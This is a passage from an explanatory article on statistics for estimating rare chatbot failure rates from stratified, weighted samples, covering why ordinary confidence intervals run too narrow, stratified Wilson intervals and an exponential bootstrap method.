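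Pinterest checks whether its estimate depends on a few items by repeatedly redrawing items from the day's sample. An evaluator who finds that an estimate depends heavily on one failure should first check its label, since a single grading error could account for much of the estimate. If the label is right, the failure has to stay in the sample, and the best remedy is to sample more conversations from its stratum.

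### Confidence intervals for a few weighted failures

The sample from a single low-risk stratum may contain no failures, which creates the same problem that auditors face with error-free samples. The stratum then adds nothing to the estimated standard error, so the usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is too narrow.

With the Neyman allocation, there is a 44% chance that the 8,105 ordinary conversations contain no failures. In that case, if the other strata produce their typical 16 and 66 failures, the estimate is 394 failures per million, with an interval of about 290 to 500 that barely includes the true value of 488. Over many repetitions, nominal 95% intervals computed this way would miss the true value about one time in five.

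Liu found the same problem in simulations for YouTube. With 1,000 sampled videos and no violations in the low-risk group, the estimated standard error was 40% too small on average. In a simulation with five strata similar to YouTube's, ordinary confidence intervals performed poorly until the sample reached about 100,000. Oversampling risky videos makes this worse because it leaves fewer reviews for the low-risk strata.

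A common remedy for small counts is to add a few imaginary successes and failures before calculating the interval. One standard method adds two of each. In the chatbot's ordinary stratum, two imaginary failures would add 242 per million to the estimate, which is half the true total. Another method adds half a failure, which would still add 60 per million.

Liu recommends the stratified Wilson interval for YouTube's data. An ordinary Wilson interval contains every true rate that would make the observed count unsurprising, so its width doesn't shrink to zero when there are no failures. It also in effect adds imaginary cases to the sample, and the stratified version adjusts how many it adds to each stratum according to the width of the overall interval. In Liu's simulations, the stratified version contained the true value slightly more often than its stated confidence level. With about 25,000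 samples, when it missed, it was too high about as often as too low.

Chen and colleagues developed another method, the exponential bootstrap, for samples in which every case may have a different weight:

1. Multiply the weight of each observed failure by a random number from an exponential distribution with an average of 1, and add up the results.
2. Repeat this 10,000 times. For a 90% interval, the lower limit is the 5th percentile of the totals.
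3. For the upper limit, add one imaginary failure to each total, also multiplied by a random number, and take the 95th percentile.

The imaginary failure allows for a kind of failure that the sample missed. If a uniform sample of n conversations contains no failures, this method gives an upper limit of 3 ÷ n, the same as the auditors' bound. An older method, the Poisson bootstrap, has no imaginary failure, so it gives an upper limit of zero. In Waymo's simulations, the bootstrap's intervals missed the true rate almost every time when events were very sparse.

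The imaginary failure needs a weight. With strata, the developer can use the largest possible one, which is 121 for the chatbot.

| Failures found in the ordinary stratum | Estimate per million | Usual 95% interval | Exponential bootstrap, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 394 | 290–500 | 300–850 |
| 1 | 515 | 260–770 | 340–1,080 |

The upper limits are much higher because a few unseen failures in the ordinary stratum would add hundreds per million.

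When weights vary continuously, the largest possible weight is often too large to give a useful interval. Chen and colleagues instead estimate a typical large weight from the sampling probabilities, and use the largest observed weight if that is greater. This worked well in most of their simulations, but not when the design sampled risky cases too heavily. In one such simulation, intervals that should have missed the true value 10% of the time missed it more than 35%.

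The method also keeps results for different categories consistent. Suppose an evaluator finds 100 mild failures, each with a weight of 1, and one severe failure with a weight of 100. An established method gives a lower limit of 84 for the mild failures alone but 68 for both kinds together, even though adding failures can't reduce the total. Chen and colleagues' version for strata gives 84 for the mild failures and 103 for both kinds together.

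They leave intervals for the difference between two weighted rates to future work, although developers need them to compare prevalence before and after a mitigation. For the effect within the high-risk stratum, standard methods for comparing two proportions work well because every conversation there has the same weight and failures are common. None of these intervals accounts for grader mistakes or outdated stratum shares, so the developer has to check both separately.
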